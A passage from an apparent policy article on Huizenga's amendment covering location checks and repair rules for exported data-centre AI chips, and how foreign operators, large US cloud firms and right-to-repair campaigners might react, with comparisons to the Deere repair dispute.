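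Chip customers have been quiet. Many of the largest are American cloud companies, and Huizenga's amendment would not apply to chips in the United States. The customers with a direct grievance are mostly foreign cloud companies and data-centre operators, which have no vote in American elections. Nobody seems to have counted them, but there are probably hundreds or low thousands, compared with more than 200,000 farmers in the Deere class. They also depend on Nvidia for scarce chips, and an operator that complained loudly about location checks might look as if it had something to hide.

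A binding inside the United States would anger different owners, including some of the richest companies in the world, which have their own lobbyists and would not need 200,000 allies. They could argue that the lock exposed their customers' data or put expensive equipment out of use, and threaten to build abroad.

So far, repair campaigners do not appear to have argued against locks on data-centre chips. Their fight over servers in Colorado was about manuals, parts and tools, and few other states' repair laws cover such chips. Location reporting also gives them little to object to, because a tracked chip runs normally after an independent shop replaces a part.

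Huizenga's amendment could change that, because one clause lets an American company vouch for its own chips abroad instead of using trackers only if it controls their operation, disposal and repair. Its own staff must do the repairs or supervise them directly. If an independent repairer in Malaysia fixed an accelerator, the owner could lose its simplest way of complying, even if the repair was sound. The rule has a purpose, since someone could easily swap a working chip for a dead one at a repair shop. Deere's customers heard similar reasons for keeping repairs with the dealer, and a data-centre operator who had to wait for an approved technician would have much the same complaint as they did.
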